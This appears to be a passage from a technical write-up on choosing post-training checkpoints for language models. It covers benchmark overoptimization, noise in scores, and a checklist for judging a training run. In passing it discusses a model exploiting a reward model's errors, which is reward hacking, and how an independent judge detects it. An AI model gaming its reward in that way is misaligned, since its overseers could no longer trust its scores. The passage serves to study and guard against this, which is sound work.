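Ettinger and colleagues trained at several learning rates for both SFT and DPO, shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark results, and then tested each candidate with a set of informal questions they call "vibe tests". The final SFT model for reasoning is a weighted average of the weights of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

Reading a model's outputs can catch faults that automatic scoring misses. The Olmo 3 benchmarks remove the model's reasoning before scoring an answer, so a model that repeats itself or switches languages while reasoning loses no points if its final answer is right. However, readers of a small sample will probably miss rare failures, and they may share the reward model's bias toward confident or well-formatted text.

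### Choosing the best checkpoint can overoptimize too

Lambert and colleagues tested their RLVR checkpoints every 100 steps at 8 billion parameters and every 40 at 70 billion, and at both sizes they released a checkpoint from before the end of the run. They chose the smaller model's checkpoint for its results on MATH and IFEval, which measure skills that the RLVR prompts trained. At 405 billion parameters, they kept the last checkpoint they had saved, after computing limits ended the run at 75 steps while the MATH score was still rising.

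The highest of several checkpoint scores tends to overstate that checkpoint's quality, even if all the checkpoints are equally good. Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter run had about 625 steps, enough for 15 tests. Olmo 3 reports test noise on IFEval with a standard deviation of 0.88 points. If 15 equally good checkpoints had independent scores with that much noise, the highest score would average 1.5 points above the true level. The effect is probably smaller for Tülu 3, whose tests involve less random sampling, but the model's reported gain on IFEval was only 0.6 points.

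Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a development benchmark is a mild form of overoptimization, with the benchmark as the proxy. Chance alone inflates the reported gain but doesn't make the policy worse. A systematic flaw in the benchmark is more harmful. IFEval, for example, covers a short list of constraint types, so selection favors the checkpoint that has specialized most in those types. Choosing among 15 checkpoints applies little pressure by itself, but the pressure accumulates because the same benchmarks also guide choices of data, learning rates and KL coefficients.

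Rufus-Air chose checkpoints in two ways. In SFT, the training loss fell throughout the three epochs, from 0.42 at the end of the first to 0.34 at the end of the third, but scores on held-out benchmarks leveled off within the first epoch. Chang and colleagues took a checkpoint from that plateau, at step 3,799 of 7,112, where the exact choice hardly mattered. In the coding stage, they took the checkpoint with the highest LiveCodeBench score and reported that same score as the stage's result, so some of the 7.3-point gain may be luck. The steady rise before the peak suggests that most of it is real.

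The checkpoint with the best validation score may not do best on new tasks. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a GRPO run had its best validation score at step 145. On 256 other tasks, that checkpoint succeeded 61.2% of the time and the final one, from step 150, succeeded 61.9% of the time, a difference well within the error of about one point on each. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) used a cleaner procedure, comparing checkpoints on 150 development examples and fixing the choice before running the 945 examples used for the reported results.

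Lambert and colleagues applied the same principle to the whole Tülu 3 recipe, using an unseen evaluation suite to check the sequence of stages, the SFT data mixture and the amount of preference data. They don't report comparing the released RLVR checkpoints with others from the same runs, so the suite tests the recipe more directly than it tests the choice of checkpoint.

The 8-billion-parameter model's unseen average rose slightly during RLVR, but only because of a 4.5-point gain on GPQA, one of the noisiest tests. The other four scores fell by about half a point on average. On the 148 problems of the coding test, the model solved 17 after SFT, 14 after DPO and 11 after RLVR. These changes are small enough to be noise, but so is the gain in the average. The suite is better evidence for the recipe as a whole than for the RLVR stage at this size.

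The unseen suite also has no safety test, so it cannot confirm or contradict the safety losses. Tests also do not stay unseen for long. GPQA and the English part of AGIEval, a set of exam questions, were in Tülu 3's unseen suite, but a year later they were in the suite the Olmo 3 team used to choose its checkpoints.

### A procedure for judging a run

| When | What to check | Failure it catches |
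|---|---|---|
| Before training | Set a target score, a minimum for every other skill that matters (including safety and chat), and tests to leave unopened | Changing the criteria after seeing the results |
| Every step | KL divergence, perplexity, length, the share of cut-off responses, and the distribution of rewards | Collapse, runaway length, and a few responses with extreme scores |
| Every saved checkpoint | Each benchmark separately, against the checkpoint that entered the stage | Losses that an average dilutes |
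| Every few checkpoints | A judge unrelated to the reward model, comparing responses of similar length on new prompts | Exploitation of the reward model's errors |
| Shortlisted checkpoints | People reading ordinary answers, the highest-scoring answers and the written reasoning | Faults that no benchmark scores |
| Choosing | The earliest checkpoint that meets every minimum and whose target score is within noise of the best | Lucky peaks and needless drift |
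| After choosing | The unopened tests, once | Overfitting to the development benchmarks |

The minimum scores need the most thought, because a team can protect only the skills it measures. Chang and colleagues wanted Rufus-Air's last stage to make responses more helpful and more harmless, but none of their benchmarks measures safety. The minimums also have to allow for noise, or the team will reject good checkpoints by chance. A test with 300 prompts, such as Do-Anything-Now, has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be noise, but a fall of 20 should stop the run.

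Favoring the earliest adequate checkpoint is a precaution, but it can miss real gains when scores are still rising, as they were for Tülu 3 at 405 billion parameters. In that case, it is better to extend the run and apply the same checks to the new checkpoints. If results on the held-out tests don't support the final choice, using them to pick another checkpoint turns them into development tests, and the next choice will need new held-out tests.
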